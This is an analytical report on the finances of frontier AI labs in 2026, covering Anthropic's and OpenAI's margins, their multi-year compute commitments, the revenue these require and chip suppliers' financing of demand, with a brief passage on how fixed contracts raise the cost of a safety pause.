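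SemiAnalysis attributes much of the recent improvement to the falling cost of producing each piece of output, according to R&D World. The firm also estimates, as quoted by Tunguz, that a megawatt of computing costs a lab $10–15 million, presumably per year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At those rates, a lab can serve its customers with a fraction of its machines and use the profit to fund research on the rest.

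In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's gross margin was 85%, and research used about 73% of its compute. In Amodei's model of a mature lab, a lab is profitable when the first figure is higher than the second. But the model ignores staff, selling and other costs, which more than used up Anthropic's surplus and left it with a small operating loss.

When Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compared Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai, all three had expenses two to three times their revenue. Anthropic was then forecasting profitability by 2028, but it made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, about two years early. That error is a reason to be careful with any forecast about labs, including pessimistic ones.

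### What the accounts can settle

Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that a frontier lab can be a sound business. For nine months, its customers paid for its computing, its research and the cash part of its wages, while it was still spending more on research than on serving them. One objection is that the surplus is thin. The adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15%, so a 15% fall in prices, with the same usage, would have wiped out that quarter's adjusted profit. Another is that Anthropic has run a surplus only in 2026, during a shortage in which customers had few alternatives.

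OpenAI's results support the view that labs are research programmes with products attached, or at least that investors still pay for most of what OpenAI does beyond serving its customers. They do not show that the spending is foolish. A lab that is mainly a product business might also lose money for years while it builds a consumer business with a billion users. OpenAI's accounts would distinguish the two views better if they showed how much of its $21 billion of quarterly costs went on free users, paying customers and research.

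These figures give less support to the third view, that chip suppliers finance their own demand. No customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%, according to Sacra. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the cloud companies that own shares in Anthropic, therefore provided at most about a quarter of its revenue as customers, and probably less, which limits how much their purchases could have inflated its sales. But a supplier's help with costs can be just as important as help with sales, and most of the help with costs is still to come. Broadcom has agreed to cover losses on a $63 billion lease of chips if Anthropic defaults, Dina reports, and deliveries under the lease do not begin until 2027.

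The most useful missing figure is the profit on each model. SemiAnalysis puts the gross margin on inference for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 above 85%, but that excludes the cost of developing the model. Without development costs, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's surplus comes from models that each cover their own costs or from one or two very successful ones whose profits cover losses on the others.

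The accounts allow a rough version of the test that Sevilla and colleagues applied to GPT-5, which had earned back about 40% of its development cost when OpenAI replaced it after four months. If Anthropic's whole research expense for the first half of 2026 was $9.7 billion, its third-quarter gross profit of about $14 billion was enough to repay it, even after subtracting $3.9 billion of selling and other costs, which leaves about $10 billion. That is a far better result than GPT-5's, but it treats six months of research as the cost of everything Anthropic sold in the next three months. Some of those sales came from older models, and some of the research will only bring in revenue later.

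A breakdown by model would also show how quickly each model's sales fall after a competitor releases a better one. This matters more for Anthropic than for most companies, because its newest models bring in most of its revenue and it has to pay for research whether or not the next model succeeds.

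## Whether revenue can keep up with computing commitments

Anthropic buys computing years ahead and charges customers for most of it by usage. Its contracts with cloud companies and chip suppliers fix much of what it will pay into the 2030s, while many of its customers can cut their spending at short notice. A lab whose sales cover its costs this quarter may still be unable to pay what it has committed to for 2029.

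Many businesses commit to future costs without knowing whether their revenue will cover them. A café, for example, signs a ten-year lease although nobody has promised to buy its coffee. The risk depends on how steady its sales have been and how fast the rent rises. Anthropic has had very large sales for about a year, and its computing costs are about to rise steeply.

Amodei discussed this risk at the DealBook Summit, a business conference, in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. This is cautious, but he said it before Anthropic signed its largest cloud contracts, with Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April.

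### Anthropic's contracts

The prospectus, as amended on 2 November 2026, lists $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A second amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due by the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion. Both increases are under 1%, so the calculations below use the earlier figures.

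| Supplier | Amount | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | Not reported | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
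| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As with Amazon, but Anthropic can also drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Not reported | Not reported |

The figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The Broadcom and AMD figures and SpaceX's notice period come from an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, so Anthropic may have changed them since. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda.

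The Amazon deal alone gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

The $895 billion excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that have no fixed price yet. Most of that is for Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031.

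### Why earlier totals were lower

In September, Reuters reported that six Anthropic computing deals totalled $518 billion, in a story KSL carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The deals were with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Anthropic told investors that it either could not cancel about 80% of the total or would owe it regardless of use. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom deals add up to almost exactly that share.

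When the prospectus became public in October, Kahn counted at least $475 billion of future purchases from cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion with leases of computing chips included. The November figure of $895 billion covers nearly everything Anthropic has signed, including leases on facilities that have not opened.

Some of the increase was new spending. Between the September draft and the November amendment, Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft grew from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and those to Google grew by about $10 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company rushed to secure capacity after unexpectedly high demand for Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

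A total can also be lower because of a deliberate choice about what to count. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion in signed contracts for Anthropic. It leaves out data-centre leases because tenants often resell the space as cloud computing, so including the leases could count the same money twice.

### What customers have promised in return

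At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed customer contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered. That equals about 1% of its computing commitments and would cover roughly eight weeks of the $69.8 billion due in the year starting in October.

The comparison makes Anthropic look weaker than it is. Customers who pay by use may keep paying for years without a commitment, as households do for electricity. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that Anthropic's customers from a year earlier, including any who left, now spend nine times as much in total. So far, the lack of commitments has mostly helped Anthropic, because customers have also been free to buy more without negotiating a new contract.

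Customers could cut back just as quickly, though, and unlike most electricity customers, they have several suppliers competing to offer them a better product every few months. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum spending, in exchange for lower prices. The prospectus states, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

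### OpenAI's contracts and plans

OpenAI has published no accounts of this kind, so outsiders have to add up what its suppliers disclose. In mid-November, AIStockWire put the total at $730.4 billion, counting each contract at its full possible value. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion, Amazon for $138 billion, and CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras together for the remaining $42.4 billion. OpenAI can partly cancel the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts. No public document shows whether it can cancel the other $688 billion.

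The Oracle contract runs for five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). Spread evenly, it would cost $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

Oracle said in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded after it raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That presumably means Oracle has the money to build the data centres. This is good news for OpenAI's supply of computing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will be able to pay for it.

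OpenAI's spending plans and its contracts have similar totals, but a lab can trim a plan far more easily than a contract. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives a planned total of $750 billion by 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) cites the higher figure of $856 billion from a presentation to investors. In the same presentation, OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion of cash, so its own plan assumes that it will need a great deal of outside money before its sales catch up.

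### How much revenue Anthropic needs

Suppose Anthropic pays the $448 billion in equal amounts from October 2026 to the end of 2030. That is four and a quarter years, so it pays about $105 billion a year. The revenue it needs is then:

> yearly payments for compute ÷ compute's share of revenue

Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. To keep its computing commitments at that share of revenue, it would need about $182 billion a year, 2.7 times the annual rate of its third-quarter sales ($68 billion).

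In the second quarter, Anthropic spent only 48% of its revenue on compute. At that ratio, the revenue target is about $220 billion. The lower percentage produces a higher target because Anthropic would keep more of each dollar for salaries, other costs and profit.

An even payment schedule is unrealistic, because suppliers charge for capacity as they deliver it and much of this capacity does not exist yet. The filing allows a slightly better estimate, with $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months and about $378 billion over the following 39 months.

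| Period | Compute payments per year | Revenue needed at 58% | Revenue needed at 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even payments, October 2026 to December 2030 | $105 billion | $182 billion | $220 billion |
| First 12 months | $70 billion | $120 billion | $145 billion |
| Next 39 months | $116 billion | $200 billion | $242 billion |

Payments will probably keep rising within those 39 months as data centres open, so the target for 2030 is likely to be higher than the figure in the last row. Anthropic will also rent some computing that it hasn't yet signed for.

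Anthropic has been growing fast enough to make these targets plausible. Steady growth of just under 50% a year from the third quarter would bring in enough over the whole period to keep compute at 58% of revenue, and just under 60% a year would meet the stricter ratio. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The first year requires faster growth than those annual rates, about 24% *a quarter*, to reach revenue of $120 billion by September 2027.

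Buyers of Anthropic's shares are counting on something similar. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, while steady growth of just under 50% a year would produce about $310 billion. PitchBook assumed gross margins of 40–50%, much lower than the filing later showed, so somewhat less revenue might have justified that valuation, but investors have since paid a much higher price.

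### What happens if growth stops

Both ratios assume that Anthropic wants to keep roughly its 2026 margins. It would need less revenue just to pay its bills. Apart from compute, its operations used about $4.5 billion of cash in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year at that rate. If those costs stayed the same, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $123 billion a year to cover them and its computing contracts, which is 1.8 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

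At the end of September, Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Sean puts the total at 2.1 times the computing payments due over the following year, not counting the proceeds of the November share sale.

If revenue never grew beyond its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would be about $20 billion short in the first year and about $66 billion short in each year after that. Its cash and the proceeds of the share sale, at most about $213 billion together, would last until sometime in 2030. This crude calculation suggests that a pause in growth would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly. A fall in revenue would be much more dangerous. If sales halved, the money would run out around spring 2029.

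OpenAI's revenue leaves less room for its computing commitments. If its $750 billion plan covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it would spend an average of $150 billion a year on compute. To keep that to 58% of revenue, it would need about $259 billion of sales a year, more than five times its current rate. Its sales did not cover its costs in 2026.

### Whether demand is still growing fast enough

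Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mostly on temporary problems. He says users disliked several of its models, OpenAI's competing model Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data deterred some people from using its best model. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and Sacra's estimate of $80 billion in annualized revenue by the end of October fits that forecast. Anthropic itself expects its growth rate to decline over time.

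OpenAI's figures are more worrying. Its annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was about the same at the end of November, though OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two months is a short time, and some customers may have moved back to Anthropic as its models improved. But OpenAI would struggle to meet its computing commitments if its revenue stayed flat for several quarters.

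Investors in the suppliers seem to agree. When the Financial Times reported on 8 October that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearer $50 billion than $70 billion, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8%, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The two figures differed only in how they counted sales through cloud partners, and OpenAI had not lost any customers.

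Surveys suggest that businesses have plenty of room to expand their use of AI but are in no hurry to do so. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. In Futurum Group's survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, cited in its *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 63% said their organisations put a tenth or less of their technology budget into AI, and 78% planned to spend more over the next year.

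Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small group of customers that spend far more than the typical business. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, providing 74% of its revenue at an average of $2.2 million each. To reach $182 billion with the same mix of customers, Anthropic would need either five times as many customers of this size or an average of about $11 million from each existing one. Spending that much is more plausible for a bank with thousands of programmers than for a firm with fifty.

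It now depends slightly less on a few very large customers. The top five provided about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but 21% in the third quarter alone.

### Falling prices and customers who can switch

Labs usually charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut prices further.

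A price cut does no harm if the lab's costs fall just as fast, but fixed contracts make that harder. Under a long contract, efficiency helps only if the lab can sell what the machines produce. Suppose a lab pays $100 for capacity that produces 100 units of work, and sells each unit for $2. Better software then doubles the output to 200 units, and competition halves the price to $1. If the lab sells all 200 units, it still takes in $200. If customers want only 150, it takes in $150 and still pays $100 for the capacity. A lab that rented by the month could return the quarter of its machines it no longer needed.

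Whether lower prices raise total spending therefore matters a lot, and Anthropic's third quarter provides some recent evidence. Without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts that Nolan reported, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the average price fell by a little over 3%. Usage, valued at the old prices, rose by about 52%.

Spending rose as prices fell, but a 3% discount can hardly explain a 52% rise in use. Better tools and new customers probably explain most of it. The figures are also little guide to what would happen if prices halved, when Anthropic would need twice the usage to earn the same revenue.

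Growing use of AI agents is the best reason to expect that much extra demand. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day. An agent that writes and tests software can work for hours and use far more tokens, and a company can run hundreds of them at once. Cheaper tokens make more of that work worth doing. But businesses notice bills this large, and an agent that does the same job with fewer tokens saves its owner money and reduces the lab's revenue.

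Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what labs can charge for older abilities. The best ones are Chinese and were some months behind the leading labs in late 2026. Several cloud companies can offer the same open model, so competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. Anthropic gets more than 80% of its revenue from models that are six months old or less, so it mostly sells abilities that open models have only just matched or don't yet have. If the gap closed to a few weeks, Anthropic would have very little time to charge a premium for each new model.

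Customers can also move between the leading labs. Switching takes some effort for businesses that have built their tools around Claude, but Mowshowitz's account of the third quarter suggests that a few disappointing releases can slow a lab's growth within months. This may not matter much for the industry as a whole, because the money goes to another lab that also needs computing, but the lab that loses customers still has to meet its computing commitments.

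### Cancelling, reselling and delaying

Capacity rented at short notice makes up about half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. This is its most flexible computing, since it could presumably stop renewing the rentals if demand fell. According to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), the company plans to replace this capacity with long-term supply, partly through its Anthropic Direct programme, in which other companies run dedicated data centres for it. That will leave it with less computing it can cut if demand falls.

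Anthropic could also save money quickly by leaving its deal with SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that under the May 2026 version, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029, and either company could leave with 90 days' notice. But SpaceX would be most tempted to leave during a shortage of computing capacity, when Anthropic would need it most.

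About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either comes with a right to terminate or depends on conditions that suppliers still have to meet, such as getting financing or permits. Only $4.3 billion of this falls due in the first year. Radar Digital adds that suppliers who can't borrow may deliver late or not at all. In a slump, their failures could free Anthropic from some payments it no longer wanted to make, but it couldn't choose which.

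A lab with too much capacity could try to rent it out, if its contracts allow that. This works well when one lab has had a bad year and the others are short of chips, but renters would be harder to find if demand fell everywhere and all the labs were trying to rent out machines at the same time.

Renegotiation may be more useful than any of these, at least with smaller suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that AI labs' commitments to Nscale amount to 3,133 times one year's revenue for the company. A supplier in that position would be ruined if its main customer went bankrupt, so it has good reason to accept later payments. Google and Amazon could survive Anthropic's failure, so they have less reason to agree to a delay, though as shareholders they would also lose money.

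### The cost of slowing down

Fixed contracts also affect whether a lab can afford to delay a model for safety reasons. If Anthropic decides that its next model is too dangerous to train or release for now, its founders can outvote shareholders who object to the delay, but the company still owes its suppliers about $70 billion over the year.

A short delay would still cost Anthropic little. It can use the idle chips to serve customers or give some of the chips to safety researchers, and while computing is scarce it could reduce its rentals at short notice. Most of the cost comes from selling an older model for longer. If Anthropic's revenue is growing by just under 50% a year and a six-week delay pushes all of that growth back by six weeks, it loses about 4% of its sales. Amodei announced a delay of roughly that length in November 2026, and Anthropic can easily afford it.

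By contrast, a year's delay would, on the same assumptions, cut Anthropic's average revenue from $182 billion a year to about $123 billion, just enough to cover its computing contracts and other cash costs. That assumes its customers stayed while competitors released better models. Without the fixed contracts, Anthropic could respond to a year of lower sales by renting fewer machines.

The contracts therefore make a long pause more expensive, and they may affect decisions well before anyone proposes one. Managers who need revenue to grow by 24% a quarter have a strong reason to interpret an ambiguous safety test result favourably. The pressure is probably greater at OpenAI, which has larger commitments relative to its sales and no surplus to fall back on.

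If all the leading labs paused together, it would cost each less than pausing alone, because customers would have no better model to switch to. But all of them would have spare chips at once, which would lower the price of renting them out. Labs could reduce the cost of a safety pause by negotiating in advance the right to postpone deliveries during one. The exit terms reported from Anthropic's filing cover broken contracts, late capacity and failed financing, but not safety.

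## How much of the demand for chips the sellers finance

Nvidia reported selling $115.8 billion of products in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, and the company's gross margin was 74.8%. Nvidia's financing helped some customers buy its products, but its largest financing promises support sales it has not yet made.

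### Who buys Nvidia's chips

Nvidia divides its data-centre sales between hyperscalers and all other customers, including neoclouds and industrial companies. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion and the other customers $47.5 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Sales to the other customers had almost tripled in a year. In August, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) reported that these customers provided about half of the data-centre business. Their share was 45% in the July quarter and 44% in the October quarter.

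The customers most likely to need a seller's help are in the second group, but the split is only a rough guide. Some companies in that group could pay cash, and a hyperscaler may buy chips to rent to OpenAI, which pays part of the rent with investors' money, some of it from Nvidia. Nvidia also moved one company into the hyperscale group during the July quarter because the company's business model had changed.

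In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that one direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue. Over the half-year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%, or 44% together. Nvidia doesn't name them, and some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies. A customer with 16% of sales could therefore be a cloud company buying for itself or a manufacturer whose servers go to a dozen buyers.

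The hyperscalers' own budgets are the best evidence that much of the demand doesn't depend on Nvidia's money. In August, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, expected the five largest hyperscalers to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, Wallstreetcn reports. Nvidia could finance only a small part of that.

Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027. Weekly sales would rise by only about 4% from the previous quarter, because 12% growth in total revenue includes the effect of a 14th week. Nvidia's forecasts tend to be cautious. It had predicted $108 billion for the October quarter, and actual revenue was higher.

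### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest promise to a customer is a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building the campus and will lease it to OpenAI. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover defined parts of the rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults.

The amount Nvidia could owe under the guarantee starts at zero and rises as SB Energy finishes each of nine planned construction phases. SB Energy expects to finish the first in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. The amount added by each phase then falls over a 20-year lease as OpenAI pays. If the phases were equal, each would add just under $12 billion.

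Even after a default, Nvidia would owe only the shortfall (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In*). If the guaranteed value of one lease were $10 billion and a new tenant agreed to pay the equivalent of $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The rating agency S&P treats part of the guarantee as Nvidia's own debt, adding $4.2 billion in fiscal 2029 and about $37.7 billion by fiscal 2032, which is roughly a third of the maximum.

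In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. This is valuable to Nvidia because OpenAI is designing its own chips. The campus would have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. At the prices Foxconn's chairman gave for Nvidia's newest systems, the server racks would cost around $138 billion. Nvidia would receive only part of that, since other companies make memory and assemble the racks, but it could sell replacements later in the leases.

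Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site. According to a Wallstreetcn headline from August, it also planned to invest $3 billion in SB Energy, which would give it a stake in both the landlord and the tenant.

Nvidia's guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Cape Fear Advisors found nine events in the contract that would release Nvidia, three of which depend on a rating, but the public version doesn't show the rating levels. The commitment could last for decades if OpenAI never earns the rating.

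No part of the campus will open before 2028, so the guarantee can't explain Nvidia's sales in 2026. It could affect sales for the rest of the decade, partly by keeping competitors' chips out.

### Broadcom's cover for Anthropic

Broadcom has promised to cover losses on Anthropic's $63 billion chip lease, with deliveries beginning in 2027. This support is more direct than backing a building because it covers the chips themselves.

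After a default, a second tenant could install new machines in the Ohio campus's buildings, but whoever took over Anthropic's chips would get machines that had already aged, probably at a time when fewer companies wanted them.

Anthropic has enough cash that it looks unlikely to default soon, but its fixed payments for computing will rise steeply over the next few years. Lenders had also become more worried about Broadcom by August, when Wallstreetcn reported that the company planned to raise $100 billion of debt off its balance sheet and that the price of insuring its bonds against default had reached a record.

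Nvidia and Broadcom compete for the same customers, so some of their financing affects which supplier's chips a lab buys more than how many it buys. If Broadcom had refused to back the lease, Anthropic might have bought chips from Nvidia or Amazon instead. Adding up all the suppliers' financing would therefore overstate how much new demand it created, because some of the sales would otherwise have gone to another supplier.

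### Nvidia's stake in OpenAI

Nvidia has paid much less into OpenAI than the $100 billion that critics often cite to show how circular the industry has become. That figure comes from a plan Nvidia announced in September 2025 to invest up to that amount in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

Four months after the announcement, Nvidia valued all its holdings in private companies at $22.3 billion. By late August 2026 it had publicised investments totalling nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, including Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In July it had also committed to buy another $25 billion of shares in labs, companies that finance data centres and other private businesses. Even if all this money were for OpenAI, the total would be less than $75 billion, so at least a quarter of the original plan was neither paid nor promised.

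Nvidia's figures leave out the money that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in labs. That money also helps the labs pay for computing, and some of it reaches Nvidia when the three companies buy chips to serve the labs.

### Nvidia's other support, and what it owes its suppliers

Nvidia had promised more than half of its roughly $530 billion in commitments to its own suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing. The commitments are often quoted only as a total, which makes Nvidia's support for its customers look much larger than it is.

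| Nvidia's commitment | 26 July 2026 | 25 October 2026 | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion | $390 billion | Nvidia's suppliers |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion | $118 billion | OpenAI and neoclouds, among others |
| Agreements to rent unsold capacity | $36 billion | $32 billion | Neoclouds |
| Leases and cloud services in Nvidia's name | $74 billion | $102 billion | Nvidia and some customers |
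| Future share purchases | $25 billion | $20 billion | Labs, data-centre financiers and other companies |
| Nvidia's own equipment | $8 billion | Not included | Nvidia |

The July figures come from Nvidia, and most of the October ones come from Cape Fear Advisors. The July column adds up to $530.5 billion, of which up to $190 billion, or 36%, could help customers. That $190 billion consists of the guarantees, the rental agreements, the future share purchases and $20 billion of leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to other companies.

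The $540 billion total that Shilov reported in November is exactly the sum of Nvidia's supply commitments, guarantees and rental agreements. Adding the leases, cloud services and future share purchases gives $662 billion, even without equipment. Leaving these out makes it seem that Nvidia's commitments had hardly grown. Most of the increase since July went to suppliers.

Supply commitments carry a different risk from guarantees. If chip sales fell, Nvidia might have to pay for memory it no longer needed. It can cancel or reschedule some of these orders before they become firm, sometimes at a cost. The commitments show that Nvidia expects strong demand, but they don't help anyone buy its chips.

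#### Share purchases

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October, almost twelve times as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that this leaves Nvidia "double exposed", because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. He also thought Nvidia could afford the purchases.

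Some of the money went to companies that are not labs. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of the year but added only $31.0 billion to its private holdings. Much of the difference presumably went into listed companies.

#### Neoclouds and leases

When Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's unsold capacity, the neocloud can take that capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price. Nvidia would therefore have to rent it mostly when demand was weak. By October, Nvidia had made the promise conditional on the neocloud first arranging its financing and getting the machines running.

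Nvidia also guarantees $3.5 billion of rent that neoclouds owe on their data centres, and the neoclouds have set aside $712 million in case they default. The October total for guarantees includes a new item of $9.5 billion. Nvidia had not paid out on any of its guarantees by then.

Leases in Nvidia's own name grew from $45 billion in July to $74 billion in October. Nvidia intended to use $25 billion of the July total for its own engineering and testing and to pass the other $20 billion on to customers. Signing a lease for a customer is a bigger commitment than guaranteeing the customer's own lease, because Nvidia is the tenant and owes the rent for about fifteen years if the customer never takes over.

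#### The $500 billion lending plan

In August, Nvidia announced a plan with six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI computing. Nvidia offered to support up to a quarter of each deal's value. By mid-November no loans had closed, according to New York Times reporting cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Other reports suggested that lenders wanted more protection than Nvidia was offering.

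Four of the same six firms had agreed in October to a $40 billion computing lease for SpaceX, mainly on the strength of SpaceX's own credit. Lenders evidently had money for AI computing but hesitated to lend it to weaker companies, even when Nvidia would share the loss. Their hesitation supports the view that some buyers depend on sellers for credit. It also means that this plan, by far the largest in Nvidia's financing, had not yet paid for any chips.

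### Why Nvidia's profit exceeded its cash

Nvidia reported a profit of $59.7 billion for the quarter to July, but its operations brought in about $24 billion of cash. Part of the nearly $36 billion gap arose because Nvidia let customers pay later.

| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net profit | $59.7 billion |
| Increase in customers' unpaid bills | About –$22 billion |
| Gains on shares | –$7.8 billion |
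| Everything else, such as inventory and prepayments | About –$6 billion |
| Cash from operations | About $24 billion |

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the chips, even if the customer has months to pay. Payment is usually due soon after delivery, but Nvidia gives some customers with strong credit ratings 90 days to a year to pay for large orders. Gains on shares it holds also raise its profit without bringing in cash.

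Nvidia's half-year accounts show the same pattern. Profit exceeded cash from operations by $43.6 billion. Customers' unpaid bills rose by $24.6 billion and gains on shares came to $23.7 billion, together more than the gap. Nvidia also added $10.2 billion of inventory, as a company might when it expects to sell more. Other items, including bills Nvidia had not yet paid, partly offset these three.

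The longer payment terms are a form of seller financing, though probably a fairly safe one. Tunguz notes that for eight quarters Nvidia had collected payment in 43 to 46 days, before the jump to 60 in July. Unpaid bills grew to $81.0 billion in October, or about 64 days of sales. At the old pace of 45 days, customers would have owed about $57 billion, so the slower pace gave them some $24 billion of extra credit. Buyers with strong credit ratings could have borrowed that money elsewhere, so Nvidia would probably have made most of the sales anyway, perhaps a little later.

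Nvidia has been borrowing while it supports its customers. In the first half of its financial year, its operations produced $74.4 billion of cash. It spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares, $39.0 billion on buying back its own and $6.3 billion on dividends, a total of $87.7 billion. The cash from its operations did not cover both the buybacks and the investments in other companies. Nvidia also raised $24.9 billion by selling bonds.

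### Regulators and rating agencies

The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* included a section on borrowing for data centres for the first time in November 2026. The report says that GPU makers both provide guarantees for their customers and buy shares in them, which is the core of the complaint about circular financing.

Lichtenberg reports that the $3 trillion the Fed counted outside companies' reported debt consists of more than $1 trillion in leases that had not started and more than $2 trillion in other contracts and guarantees. The total covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. According to the Fed, such arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects without "an immediate, direct effect" on their own balance sheets.

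The total is the most the companies could have to pay, without discounting payments due many years from now. Nvidia's July commitments to help customers, at up to $190 billion, equal only about 6% of it, even including the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed after the period the Fed's figures cover.

On 18 August S&P affirmed Nvidia's AA rating, one of its highest. It did not put Nvidia on credit watch, its formal warning that a rating may soon change, in response to the Ohio guarantee, but it listed Nvidia's option to support up to $125 billion of deals under the lending plan as an added risk. Moody's, another rating agency, warned the same day that this support could put pressure on Nvidia's credit.

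Bond investors seemed more cautious than S&P. In late August, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt against default cost about $84,000–89,000 a year, roughly $25,000 more than for Google or Amazon, according to Wallstreetcn. Morgan Stanley thought investors were pricing Nvidia's debt more like that of a company rated BBB, several levels below Nvidia's actual rating. Even so, the price implied only a small chance of default.

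The US Securities and Exchange Commission has begun an accounting inquiry, but it is at an early stage and its focus is undisclosed. The commission has not found any wrongdoing, so the inquiry is not evidence that any sales were improper.

An older lawsuit bears more directly on what drives Nvidia's sales. Shareholders accuse Nvidia of misleading them in 2017 and 2018 about how much demand for its GPUs came from cryptocurrency mining. In March 2026 a judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all investors who bought the shares in that period. No court has ruled that Nvidia misled them, but the dispute shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell lasting demand from a temporary boom when a company reports only its total sales.

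### How much revenue depends on the support

Nvidia's revenue for the nine months to October was $293.6 billion. Its share purchases equalled about 20% of sales, up from about 3% a year earlier. Revenue rose by $146 billion over the year, while share purchases rose by $53 billion, equal to 36% of the revenue increase.

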